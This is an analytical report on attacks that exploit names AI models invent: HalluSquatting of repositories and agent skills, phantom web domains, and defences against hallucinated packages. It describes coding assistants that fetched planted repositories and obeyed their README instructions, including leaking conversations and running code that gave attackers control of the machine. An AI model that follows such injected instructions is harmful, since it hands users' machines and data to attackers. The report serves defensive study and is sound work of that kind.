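Attackers can exploit invented repository and skill names much as they exploit invented package names, at least in tests. In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit described an attack they call HalluSquatting, in which an attacker registers repository and skill names that models are likely to invent, so that agents fetch them. In their tests, popular coding assistants fetched a repository the researchers had planted and followed instructions inside it. Error rates were highest when requests left out half the address of a project too new for the model to know. Agents that looked the project up first usually got the address right.

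### A repository address has two parts

A GitHub repository's address combines the owner's account name and the project's name. Different accounts can use the same project name, and people usually refer to a project by that name alone. If a user asks an agent to clone a project (copy its repository onto the user's machine) without naming the owner, the agent has to look the owner up or guess.

If an agent guesses a repository's address wrong, the address may lead to someone else's repository, and the user gets the wrong code. If no repository exists at that address, cloning fails. But if nobody has an account under the guessed owner's name, an attacker can open one, add a repository with the project's name and wait for another agent to make the same guess.

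To see how often models guess wrong, the researchers gave six models the names of 15 projects and asked for a command to clone each one. The models were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none could use tools. Each model received each request 100 times, for a total of 9,000 queries. Ten of the projects dated from 2025 and had appeared on GitHub's list of trending projects. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018 and were among the most popular on the site.

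The models gave a wrong address in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

The researchers think the models knew the old projects from their training data and had never seen most of the recent ones. The exceptions support this. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right owner every time for two of the recent projects, both of which appeared before its training data ended. But the old projects are also far more famous than the recent ones, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of age from that of fame, and models might also do badly on an obscure project from 2015.

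Most of the wrong answers would have been useless to an attacker. In total, 27% of answers about recent projects (1,602 of 6,000) included an owner name that anyone could have registered. The share ranged from under 3% for one project to 58% for another. Many of the other wrong answers included the name of a real but unrelated account, which an attacker couldn't register because it was already taken.

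As with package names, the models mostly made different guesses. They gave 1,616 distinct wrong addresses, and only 18 registrable ones came from more than one model. But for two of the ten projects, all six models gave the same registrable address, and it made up about a third of all their answers.

The paper's abstract gives a different figure, "up to 85%" for cloning repositories, which SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* and other reports repeated. The abstract doesn't define this figure, which can't be the highest error rate (100%) or the average (92.4%). Two of the detailed results are close to 85% but don't match it exactly. GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 85.7% on the recent projects, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, gave the same registrable address in 84% of its answers about one project. The second seems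 more likely to be the source, since the abstract is about what an attacker could exploit.

### Is a guessed owner a hallucination?

A user who names only the project leaves out the owner, which the model needs. If the project is newer than the model's training data, that data can't identify the owner, and a careful person in the same position would look it up. So it is debatable whether a wrong guess is a hallucination or a failure to look up the owner.

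The researchers counted every wrong address as a hallucination, even if it led to a real repository. The 92.4% is therefore better understood as an error rate on questions that the models mostly couldn't answer from memory. The researchers also scored strictly, counting only the first address in each answer because a user would be most likely to try that one. About 10% of answers about recent projects offered more than one address.

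Still, the models could have asked who owned the project or left a blank for the user to fill in, instead of guessing. Five of the six sometimes left a blank. A model that confidently names an owner without any basis is making the same kind of mistake as one that invents a package name.

For an agent that can search the web, "failure to look up" is probably the more useful description, because better memory can't solve the problem for long. A newer model will know the projects of 2025 but will still have to guess who owns projects that appeared after its training.

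### When agents search first

The researchers also tested agents that could search the web. In one set of tests they used Cursor CLI, the command-line version of the coding assistant Cursor, with three models, five recent projects and several ways of wording the request. The agents gave a usable address in 1,381 of 1,500 runs.

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent searched the web first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) | 939 |
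| Agent did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) | 442 |

The agents chose whether to search, so this was not a randomised experiment. But the gap is so large that it is hard to explain any other way, especially since the models rarely knew the owners of recent projects when tested without tools.

Many of the 62 errors that followed a search probably involved one project whose name is easily confused with another's. When the researchers told Gemini 3 Flash to clone it, the agent searched every time and still chose a wrong address in 55% of runs.

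Whether an agent searched depended on the model and on small differences in the user's wording. The table gives averages over the five projects, with about 100 runs for each model and wording.

| Request | Gemini 3 Flash searched | Gemini 3 Flash was wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched | Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clone" the project | 99% | 12% | 21% | 79% |
| "I need to clone" the project | 95% | 13% | 53% | 49% |
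| "Print a shell command to clone" the project | 2% | 98% | 49% | 50% |

Gemini 3 Flash nearly always searched when told to do the job, but almost never when asked only to write the command. GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched more often when asked for the command. Asking a question, such as what the command was, worked best on most projects, but no wording was safe with every model and project.

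Error rates also depend on the application running the model. Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in only about 15% of 500 runs on the ten recent projects. It chose the right repository in 53 runs, always after a search. In 130 runs it chose, without searching, an address that a stranger could have registered. Cursor CLI did much better with most of the six models tested in it. Four had error rates between 1.5% and 8%, and Claude Opus 4.5 made no errors in 155 usable runs, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 71.5% of the time.

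Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI were running different models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the application. A smaller test comes closer by comparing two versions of Cursor CLI with the same model and project, with 20 runs for each wording of the request. The January 2026 version searched in 5% to 15% of runs, and every usable address it gave was the same wrong one, which was available to register. The April version searched in 95% of runs when told to clone the project and was wrong in about 6%, but it was still wrong in 90% when asked only to print the command. An application update can evidently fix most of the problem for one kind of request but not for another.

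### Skill names

The researchers found a similar weakness in ClawHub, a marketplace of agent skills for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands on its user's machine. ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills at the time. Each skill has a title for people to read and a registered name for the install command, and the two can be very different. If a user asks for a skill by its title, the assistant has to work out the registered name.

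The researchers asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills ten times each. In 127 of the 140 attempts (91%), it chose a name that the researchers classed as unregistered, and in the other 13 it found the right skill. They also tested one of ClawHub's most downloaded skills with four models, and OpenClaw chose the same wrong name in 38 of 40 attempts. Two other assistants that use ClawHub, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same kinds of mistake.

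These rates don't apply to ClawHub as a whole, because the researchers picked skills that were prone to the problem. Half had names that assistants tended to shorten, and the other half had titles that didn't match their registered names.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the names were registered. Its results section describes them as unregistered, but its ethics appendix says the researchers registered them on ClawHub for these experiments, using harmless copies of the original skills. If the copies were already listed, an assistant that searched ClawHub might have found a copy instead of inventing a name. The paper shows ClawHub's search results for English requests for three skills with Chinese documentation. Each time, the researchers' copy came first and the real skill wasn't in the top ten, so searching the marketplace could lead an assistant to an attacker's skill.

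Part of the cause was a guidance file that ClawHub publishes and assistants read whenever a user asks for a skill. The researchers gave the file to six chat models and asked what command an assistant should run to install the popular skill. The models gave the wrong, shortened name in 48 of 60 attempts. After the researchers replaced some words that recurred in the file, the number of wrong answers fell to 17. Ten of the 17 came from Claude Opus 4.6, which made the mistake every time with both versions of the file.

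With react-codeshift, agents could copy an invented name from a skill file. Here the guidance file seems to have led models to a wrong name just by repeating a word so often that they treated it as unimportant. That is good news for ClawHub, because editing its own file is much easier than retraining the models.

### How fetched text becomes instructions

Installing or importing a package can run the attacker's code, but cloning a repository only copies files. To do any damage, a HalluSquatting attacker also needs the agent to act on what it has fetched.

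When an agent opens a file, the application adds the file's text to the model's input, alongside the user's request. Language models can't reliably tell the user's instructions from instructions hidden in a file, as Ars Technica's *Hackers can use 9 of the most popular AI tools to assemble* (2026) explains. A sentence in a project's README, the file that introduces the project, can therefore have the same effect as a request from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Coding assistants also treat some files as instructions by design, such as rule files that developers write to tell agents how to work on a project.

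According to Ars Technica, the attacker in most earlier prompt injections sent the text to each victim, for instance by email. With HalluSquatting, the attacker publishes the text once and the victims' agents fetch it. Attackers could already hide instructions on a web page, but few agents will visit an obscure page, and popular pages are hard to break into. If models often give the same wrong address for a popular project, an attacker can register that address and reach agents looking for the project without breaking into anything.

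#### Tests of the whole attack

To test the whole attack, the researchers registered the most common wrong address for one popular project. They then asked six coding assistants (Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot Chat and Cline) to clone the project, 20 times each. Depending on the assistant, between 20% and 65% of attempts fetched the researchers' repository.

Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the README and acted on it without a further request. Other assistants did so only after a harmless follow-up question, such as how to run the project. The researchers report that no assistant refused because of what the files contained, even when the planted instructions were crude and openly addressed to AI agents.

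The personal assistants were at least as vulnerable once they had installed a harmful skill. The researchers tested five combinations of assistant and model, ten times each. Instructions to send out the user's conversation worked every time. Hidden code that gave the researchers control of the machine worked in all ten attempts with four combinations and in four of ten with the fifth, OpenClaw running GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 was the only model that fully inspected the skill's code before running it, and it sometimes refused.

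These tests show that each step can work with real products, but not how many people an attacker could reach. The samples are small. Four successes in 20 attempts, for example, would be consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 44%. The researchers also tested all six coding assistants on the same project, which was unusually easy to attack. The wrong address they registered made up 57% of the answers from models without tools, compared with at most 35% for the most common address for any of the ten recent projects in the main test.

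The researchers also didn't measure how often people ask for a new project by name alone. Many users probably copy the full address from the project's own page, so the model doesn't have to guess it and the 92.4% error rate doesn't apply to them.

The harmful steps ran only on the researchers' own machines. They present the attack as a way to create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control, but they did not build one. According to the ethics appendix, they added the harmful files after downloading the harmless versions, so the tests didn't show whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware scanning would have caught those files.

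The companies have since replaced the models in these tests with newer ones. A newer model may be more likely to search or better at detecting suspicious instructions, as GPT-5.4 sometimes was, but we can't tell from this study how much the risk has changed.

### How the companies responded

The researchers reported their findings to the companies between February and May 2026. Most replied that the problem was outside the scope of their security programmes:

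- GitHub said that creating a repository under an available name was expected behaviour, and that the risk came from models and agents.
- Anthropic said its programme excluded hallucinations, and that the agents in the study were other companies' products.
- OpenAI said that problems with the content of a model's responses were out of scope unless they had a further security impact that it could verify.
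- Cursor said it did not pay rewards for prompt injection, including cases where someone asks the AI to clone an untrusted repository.
- OpenClaw said the attack depended on a trusted user installing the attacker's skill.
- NanoClaw said it keeps each agent in an isolated container, so an attacker would reach only what was inside the container.

Google filed a bug report with the team responsible, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards. xAI's security programme also ruled the report out of scope, and its safety team sent a general acknowledgement. ZeroClaw had not replied when the researchers wrote the paper.

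Some of these replies are reasonable on their own terms. GitHub can't easily tell whether a new account name is one that a model tends to invent, and Anthropic doesn't control whether another company's agent searches before it clones a repository. OpenClaw's and Cursor's arguments are weaker because the user asked for a skill or repository that they had some reason to trust, and the assistant fetched a different one.

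A company can also improve its product without accepting that a report describes a security flaw. Cursor sent its reply on March 23, and the version of Cursor CLI that searched much more often dates from early April. The paper doesn't show that the report led to the change.

ClawHub sent the most detailed reply, on May 16. It agreed that wrong names were a supply-chain risk and said it was considering reserving some high-risk names, checking new skills for names close to existing ones, and making assistants confirm which skill the user meant before installing it. It also argued that registering a name was not enough for an attack, because its automated reviews and scans block malicious skills.

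Those scans are not reliable enough to settle the matter. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found two malicious skills that one account had published on ClawHub on May 17, the day after the reply. Unit 42's screenshot of the listings shows one labelled "Pass" and the other "Review".

### Changes to ClawHub and the limits of searching

ClawHub has since changed how users identify a skill. NewReleases' *0.16.0* (2026) records a May 18 update that added owners' names to search results, to help people tell apart skills with the same name. The install command in OpenClaw's earlier documentation took only the skill's registered name, but the one on its current reference page, *CLI*, takes the owner's name and the skill's name together.

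With the new command, an attacker can't intercept an installation just by registering a skill name, because the owner has to match too. But if a user gives only the skill's title, the assistant still has to find the owner, which is the same problem agents have with GitHub repositories. The change will help most if assistants take the owner from a reliable source.

An owner's name can also mislead users. In June 2026, researchers at Manifold reported that unrelated people had published 23 plugins on ClawHub under official-looking prefixes, some of which contained the name OpenClaw. After the report, ClawHub introduced a process for rightful owners to claim such names, according to VPNCentral's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools*. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* describes the process, which also covers disputes over the names of individual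 skills and relies on someone noticing the problem and asking for a review.

The HalluSquatting researchers recommend that applications make agents search before they fetch anything. The results with Cursor CLI make this the best supported of their proposals. They suggest showing the agent example plans in which a search comes first, and also changing the fetching tool so that it requires a search. Changing the tool should be more reliable, because the search would no longer depend on the model's tendencies or the user's wording.

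They also suggest that platforms forbid different owners from using the same repository name. This would be very disruptive on GitHub, where people routinely copy a project to their own account under its original name to work on it. They also propose that platforms reserve in advance the wrong names that models are likely to produce. That seems practical for the few wrong addresses that several models have in common, but the platform would have to keep reserving names as new projects became popular.

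Searching is also risky, because attackers can plant results. The security company Huntress found that Bing's AI search had recommended fake OpenClaw repositories on GitHub that installed password-stealing malware, according to VPNCentral's *Bing AI pointed users to fake OpenClaw GitHub repos that installed info-stealing*. The attack didn't require a model to invent an address. Huntress concluded that putting the malware on GitHub was enough to get it into Bing's answers. An agent that accepts the first plausible search result could also choose a fake repository, so following a link from the project's own website or documentation would be safer.

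## Can attackers exploit invented web addresses?

Language models also invent web addresses, some of which use domains nobody has registered. Phishing sites, which imitate trusted organisations to steal passwords or money, have appeared at domains that researchers' models had produced weeks earlier. But nobody has shown that the attackers got the names from a model, or that a model sent anyone to the sites.

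### Login pages for 50 brands

In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to the websites of 50 brands. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as one from a user who had lost a bookmark. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* reports that the answers contained 131 different hostnames (server names, such as `login.example.com`), which belonged to 97 domains:

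- 64 domains (66%) belonged to the right brand.
- 28 (29%) were unregistered, inactive or parked, meaning that someone owned the domain but wasn't using it.
- 5 (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

Netcraft's breakdown shows that the brands didn't control 34% of the domains, though its introduction calls them hostnames. This figure doesn't support Netcraft's conclusion that a chatbot could send more than one in three users to a site the brand doesn't own, because the test counted each domain only once. If a model gave the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, half of the domains counted would be wrong, but only 1% of the answers. Netcraft doesn't report the share of wrong answers.

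The models did worse with regional banks and credit unions than with global brands, probably because small organisations appear less often in training data.

Netcraft also found that Perplexity, an AI search engine, had recommended a fake Wells Fargo login page. The page already existed on Google's free hosting service, so Perplexity had presumably found the address rather than invented it.

### Which part of an address a stranger can claim

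In the address `login.example.com/help`, the domain is `example.com`, `login` is a subdomain and `/help` is a path. Companies called registrars sell unused domains to whoever asks first. Some cost as little as $1, according to *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Sommese and colleagues, 2025). Only a domain's owner can add subdomains and paths to it. If a model invents a path on a real bank's website, a user who follows the link sees an error page, and an attacker can't put anything there without breaking into the site.

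A stranger can register an invented domain, just as they can register a hallucinated package name. A phantom domain is an unregistered domain that a model presents as belonging to a real organisation.

Shared platforms such as GitHub can be exceptions, because part of the path may be a name that anyone can claim. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes services that deliver files directly from npm packages. If a model invents the package name in such an address, an attacker can register that name on npm.

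Attackers can use a phantom domain for more than a fake login page. Web pages often load JavaScript from other sites, and if a model invented the script's address, whoever registers that domain can run code in each visitor's browser without installing anything. A program may also send data to an outside service, and if a model invented the service's domain, the data will go to whoever registers it. An agent that opens an attacker's page might follow instructions hidden there, as in the HalluSquatting tests.

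### Unit 42's study of 913 brands

Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026, describes a much larger test. An automated system researched the products and websites of 913 brands and wrote 685,339 prompts about them. Unit 42 gave the prompts to two small models at three temperature settings but doesn't name the models, describing them only as a "mini-class" model from April 2025 and a "lite-class" model from June 2025.

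The models produced 2.1 million different addresses. Of these, 809,455 (37.3%) did not resolve, meaning they led nowhere, and security systems flagged 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious.

The 37.3% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users receive bad links, because Unit 42 designed the prompts to exploit known weaknesses, such as a model's tendency to accept a false premise. If someone asks for the address of a billing portal that doesn't exist, any address the model gives will be wrong. Unit 42 also left out answers that contained no address and counted each address once, however often it appeared.

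Most of the addresses that led nowhere were also useless to an attacker:

| What the model invented | Share of non-resolving addresses | Who could put a page there |
|---|---|---|
| A path on a registered domain | 49.7% | The site's owner |
| A subdomain of a registered domain | 39.5% | The domain's owner |
| The whole domain | 10.8% | Anyone who registers it |

On these figures, a stranger could have registered the domain in about 4% of all the addresses. The mini model produced more addresses that didn't resolve (44.6%, against 27.5% for the lite model), but the lite model was more likely to invent the whole domain. By a rough calculation from Unit 42's figures, a stranger could have registered the domain in about 5.5% of the lite model's addresses and 3% of the mini model's.

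The first row of the table is puzzling. Unit 42 says it tested the addresses with DNS, the system computers use to find a domain's server. A DNS lookup covers only the domain, so an invented page on a working site would pass this test. Unit 42 presumably counted missing pages in some other way, but it doesn't explain how.

#### 87,630 addresses or 250,000 domains?

Unit 42 gives two inconsistent figures for what an attacker could register. It counts about 87,630 addresses in which the model invented the whole domain, but also about 250,000 different unregistered domains. Each address has only one domain that someone can register, so 87,630 addresses can include at most 87,630 different domains.

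According to the report, Unit 42 got the larger figure by reducing each of the 809,455 non-resolving addresses to its domain and keeping the domains that nobody had registered. But this doesn't explain the difference, because by Unit 42's definitions the other addresses were all on registered domains.

Unit 42 may have sorted addresses by their form. In the phishing cases described below, the models often put a subdomain such as `admin` or `billing` in front of an unregistered domain. If Unit 42 classed these addresses as invented subdomains, 87,630 is too low. Alternatively, the 250,000 may include registered domains by mistake. If the categories in the table are right, there are at most 87,630 phantom domains, and probably fewer because several addresses can share a domain.

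#### Were the malicious addresses invented?

The 13,229 malicious addresses are a separate problem from phantom domains, because someone already controlled them when Unit 42 checked. Unit 42 calls them hallucinated, but the models may have reproduced some from training data. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) found malicious addresses in 4.24% of the code written for its prompts by models released in 2024, and attributed this to scam sites in the training data.

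Unit 42's temperature results fit this explanation. The share of non-resolving addresses rose from 34.6% at the lowest temperature to 43.1% at the highest, while the share of malicious ones stayed at about 0.6%. If most of the malicious addresses were invented and only matched real sites by chance, we might expect their share to change too. This is weak evidence. A malicious link is just as dangerous to the user whether it was remembered or invented.

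### What other studies have found

Nobody appears to have repeated Unit 42's study. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting* (2026), and a commentary on the website CircleID both rely on Unit 42's report. Other researchers have measured parts of the problem, though, and mostly found lower rates.

The closest comparison is Li and Gao's study of code written by four older models, two from OpenAI and two based on Meta's Llama 3.1. Depending on the model, between 1.67% and 3.35% of the domains in the code were available to register or buy. Some were real domains that their owners had let lapse, including one that had belonged to an npm package still downloaded 433 times a week. Files missing from working domains were much more common, at 13% to 23%. This is consistent with Unit 42's finding that most bad addresses are on domains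 that already have owners.

The wording of the request mattered here too. One Llama model had a rate of 0.32% on ordinary programming questions but 4.58% when the prompt asked it to recommend a package.

Li and Gao also found that the four models rarely invented the same domains, with an average overlap of 0.70%. Unit 42 considers it a sign that a domain is valuable to attackers when different models invent it, but doesn't report how often its two models invented the same one. As with package names, models might have only a few frequently invented domains in common.

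Web search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked the links that ten search-enabled models and research agents gave as sources. Between 3% and 13% of the links didn't work and had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The study counted whole addresses and didn't check how many had unregistered domains.

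When Rao and colleagues gave three newer models a tool for checking links, the share of broken links fell to under 1%. But like a registry lookup, the tool can't detect that a model invented a domain once an attacker has put up a page there.

Broken links seem to be far rarer in everyday use. *New Study*, from Ahrefs, a company that sells marketing tools, examined 16 million addresses that people had reached from AI assistants. About 0.43% led to missing pages, compared with 0.15% of addresses reached from Google. The data came from websites' visitor records, so it excludes domains that didn't exist and links that nobody clicked.

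### Phishing sites at names the models had produced

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watchlist and monitored new registrations. It describes six cases in which it linked a domain from its models to a suspicious registration. Two of the cases involved national postal services.

In the first case, the models produced 13 addresses on March 8, 2026, all on one unregistered domain that resembled the name of a postal service's online marketplace. Both models gave the domain, and it came up at every temperature setting. An attacker registered it 23 days later, on March 31, and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment details and identity documents. Unit 42 detected the registration the same day.

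In the second, the models produced a domain on February 18 that combined a postal service's name with an ordinary word. An attacker registered it 51 days later, on April 10, and copied the postal service's design, including its exact brand colour. The site showed a fake 4.8-star rating and offered visitors a malicious Android app.

The other cases involved two betting companies and two banks. One person or group registered both betting domains within 18 minutes of each other, 40 and 45 days after the models produced them. One of the bank domains had been registered before, and Unit 42 noticed a new registration after 35 days. Attackers were already using the other, which imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's models produced it.

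### Did the attackers use a model to choose the names?

Unit 42 argues that the attacker in the marketplace case found the domain the same way the researchers did, through a language model's predictions. Its evidence is files the attacker left behind from an AI coding assistant. According to Unit 42, the assistant's logs show that the attacker used it to copy the real shop, write the site's software and build a system for receiving stolen data. Unit 42 doesn't report any log in which the assistant suggested the domain. Many programmers now use such assistants, so the attacker's use of one isn't surprising.

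The order of events doesn't prove much either, because attackers were choosing names like these long before language models. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Kintis, Miramirkhani and colleagues (2017) found 2.7 million domains that combined one of 268 trademarks with other words, a practice they call combosquatting. That was 100 times the number of typosquatting domains they found. In 40% of cases, the registrant had added only one word to the brand, and the added words tended to suit the brand's business.

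A language model that has to guess a company's web address will probably do much the same, adding a suitable word to the company's name. If a model makes many thousands of these guesses, some will match names that criminals later choose independently.

Postal services are also popular targets. Lim and colleagues found a sharp rise in phishing domains that imitated the US Postal Service, in data that ends in October 2024.

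The Emirati bank case is the best evidence that this kind of coincidence happens. The attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, before the lite model was released, so Unit 42's later tests can't have been the source of the name. An older model could have suggested it, but Unit 42 says that attackers and AI models "independently converged" on it. If so, the same could have happened in the other five cases.

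The bank's domain was registered two months before the lite model came out, which contradicts Unit 42's claim that both models came out before attackers registered the malicious domains. Unit 42 gives that order of events as the reason the models can't have learned the names from training data.

Other companies have predicted malicious domains that have no apparent connection to AI-invented names. *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company EfficientIP flagged ten domains on June 9 that attackers registered on July 2, also 23 days later. Each name was a digit and five letters, with no brand name. EfficientIP hasn't explained how it predicted them, but its success shows that a correct prediction doesn't necessarily reveal how an attacker chose a name.

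A better test would compare the watchlist with equally plausible names that the models never produced. If attackers registered more of the watchlist names than the others, that would suggest they were using models, or at least coming up with similar names. Unit 42 didn't make this comparison or give evidence that any victim reached the sites through a model. Phishing sites usually get their visitors from emails and text messages.

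### Why filters miss new domains

Many web filters block sites based on their history, such as earlier reports of fraud, so they can miss a newly registered domain, which has no history. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between registration and detection for domains that attackers had registered for phishing. They also cite earlier research suggesting that 75% of victims may visit a phishing site before blocklists include it.

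Every new phishing domain has this gap, although Unit 42 presents it as an advantage of phantom domains over older kinds of phishing. Phantom domains would differ in how victims reach them, because a link supplied by a chatbot doesn't pass through an email filter that might block it.

Attackers may also benefit less from the gap when they use phantom domains. Someone who sends a million emails can get most of their victims within hours, while the owner of a phantom domain has to wait for a model to repeat the address. The site may be on blocklists by the time many people visit. The owner could delay the blocking by showing harmless pages to security scanners, which Unit 42 says some attackers do.

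### Would watching predicted names help?

Unit 42 recommends that defenders find out which domains models tend to invent and watch for anyone registering them. A registration triggers an automatic check of the owner and the content. If the site is harmless, for instance because the real company registered the name, Unit 42 removes the domain from the watchlist.

In the marketplace case, the benefit came from checking the domain on the day the attacker registered it, which is a large improvement on the 16.3-day median. The 23 days of warning before that did not protect anyone by themselves, because there was no site to visit yet. The gain may be smaller for postal services, since blocklists caught imitations of the US Postal Service after 1.4 days. A filter could instead block predicted domains before anyone registers them. This would protect users from the start, but it would also block a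 company that later registered one of those domains for its own use.

Unit 42 doesn't report how many of the watched domains people registered for harmless reasons, how often its checks wrongly called a site malicious, or how many phishing domains imitated the same 913 brands without appearing on the list. Without these figures, readers can't judge how well the watchlist works. Six cases from a list of up to 250,000 names could mean that the method is precise or that it misses almost everything.

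Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, also has a commercial interest in the answer. Singh's *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users* promotes "Advanced Phantom Squatting Detectors" as part of one of the company's filtering products, and gives no error rates either. Netcraft, which also sells monitoring, argues that brands can't register every invented domain in advance because there are too many variations. That is surely true, but a brand could afford to register the few domains that models repeat most often. The marketplace's owner, for example, could have bought the domain that both models kept producing.

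Monitoring the web addresses that models predict could be worthwhile even if no attacker has ever asked a model for one. This only requires that models predict names similar to the ones criminals choose, and the six cases suggest that they sometimes do. To find out whether models are worth using for this, researchers could compare the models' predictions with a simple list of brand names combined with common words.

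## Can models be stopped from inventing package names?

Developers can make models invent far fewer package names, and one method can keep invented names out of install commands entirely. Developers can give the model facts about real packages, have it check its own answer, restrict what it can write, or retrain it. Researchers have tested these methods mostly on small open models. They usually count a package as valid if it exists on the registry, so an invented name would count as valid once an attacker registered it.

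### The 2024 experiments

In their 2024 study, Spracklen and colleagues tried three measures to reduce invented package names. They tested them on DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, which had been one of the most accurate open models in the study, and CodeLlama 7B, which had been one of the least accurate.

Retrieval means looking up relevant facts and adding them to the prompt. The team took the 20,000 most popular PyPI packages and used Llama 2 to write questions that each package could help answer. This produced 65,000 short statements, each linking a package to a subject. For each new prompt, a search program found the five statements closest in meaning and added them, so the prompt included some real package names.

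In self-refinement, the team asked the model whether the packages it had just named were valid. If the model labeled one invalid, it had to answer again without that package, up to five times.

Fine-tuning is further training that changes the model's parameters. The team filtered the hallucinated names out of the answers from the main experiment and fine-tuned the models on the remaining 560,000 valid answers.

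The table gives the share of packages that were hallucinated.

| Model | No measure | Retrieval | Self-refinement | Fine-tuning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 16.1% | 12.2% | 13.0% | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| CodeLlama | 26.3% | 13.4% | 25.5% | 10.3% | 9.3% |

Self-refinement barely helped CodeLlama, because the model tended to classify every package as valid. Fine-tuning helped most, and adding the other two measures made little further difference.

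But fine-tuning made the models worse at programming. DeepSeek's score on the HumanEval programming problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's fell from 19.6% to 16.4%. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same fine-tuned models under different settings and found drops from 72.6% to 45.7% and from 18.3% to 4.3%. It also found that the models often failed to follow instructions about answer format.

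The training data may explain why the models became worse at solving coding problems. The answers were lists of package names, so the models were trained on hundreds of thousands of examples in which the right response contained no program. Few developers would want a coding assistant that names packages accurately but solves far fewer problems.

### Later tests of retrieval and self-checking

Djire and colleagues tested seven defences that don't change the model's parameters, using the eight small models and four programming languages described earlier. Retrieval did best, cutting the average rate from 29.7% to 18.1%. It lowered the rate in 24 of the 32 combinations of model and language. Gemma 3 1B improved the most in Ruby, from 53.9% to 3.5%.

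In JavaScript, however, retrieval made seven of the eight models worse. Gemma 3 1B's rate rose from 33.7% to 60.9%. Djire and colleagues suspect a problem with their npm search index or its settings, so the result may not apply to JavaScript in general, but it shows that a badly built index can be worse than none.

The effect of self-refinement again depended on the model. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate by between 10 and 18 percentage points in every language, but raised DeepSeek Coder 6.7B's rate in Python from 12.6% to 26.4%. In 2024 it had slightly helped the same DeepSeek model. On average it did no better than making the model always choose its most likely next token, which requires no extra computation.

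Four of the other defences change how the model chooses each token without consulting a registry. One of them, DoLa, compares the predictions of the model's early and late layers, on the theory that the late layers hold more factual knowledge. It raised the average rate to 38.0%.

Such methods were also unreliable when the prompt contained a made-up package name, since they cannot detect that the name is false. Retrieval or self-refinement gave the lowest rate in 29 of the 32 combinations in that test. With retrieval, Gemma 3 4B's rate fell from 77.2% to 11.4% in Python but was still 82.5% in Ruby.

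A coding agent can do its own retrieval by searching the web before it answers. This worked well for repository addresses in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), the HalluSquatting study.

### PackMonitor: blocking names as the model writes

With retrieval and self-refinement, a model can still write an invented package name. Liu, Liu and colleagues built PackMonitor, a program that prevents this.

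A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. PackMonitor changes the scores before the model chooses:

1. A parser reads the output as the model writes it. It ignores explanations and ordinary code, but when `pip install` appears in a block of code, it switches the restriction on.
2. PackMonitor compares the letters written so far with a list of 706,618 names from PyPI, and works out which tokens could continue at least one of them. Because a token often contains several letters, it has to follow each token letter by letter.
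3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which makes that token's probability zero. The model can end the name with a space or a line break only if the letters so far form a complete name on the list.
4. It does the same for any further packages in the command, then switches off at the end of the line.

The remaining tokens share out the probability that the blocked ones have lost:

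New probability of an allowed token = its old probability ÷ the total old probability of all allowed tokens

Suppose a registry contains three packages, `cat`, `cart` and `dog`, and a model is about to recommend `car`, which doesn't exist. PackMonitor lets the model write `car` because `cart` begins with those letters. The model then gives a line break a probability of 90%, the letter `t` 8% and everything else 2%. PackMonitor blocks the line break because `car` isn't in the registry. Only `t` can continue a registered name, so its probability rises to 100% and the command becomes `pip install cart`.

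The command now names a real package, but the model had given that name a low probability, and the package may have nothing to do with the user's task.

#### Speed and accuracy

PackMonitor turns the list into a map of every permitted spelling. Building the map for about 700,000 names took 4.4 seconds, but PackMonitor only does this once. It then stores the map and can load it in less than a tenth of a second. Responses took 7% to 28% longer with PackMonitor than without it. Liu, Liu and colleagues put the largest delay at around 0.2 seconds, although their own measurements include a delay of 0.58 seconds for CodeLlama.

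PackMonitor was tested on five open models with between 6.7 and 8 billion parameters. Another model wrote varied programming tasks designed to provoke invented names, and each tested model went through 1,000 rounds. Between 3.3% and 8.4% of the packages were hallucinated without PackMonitor, and none were with it. The models' HumanEval scores did not change.

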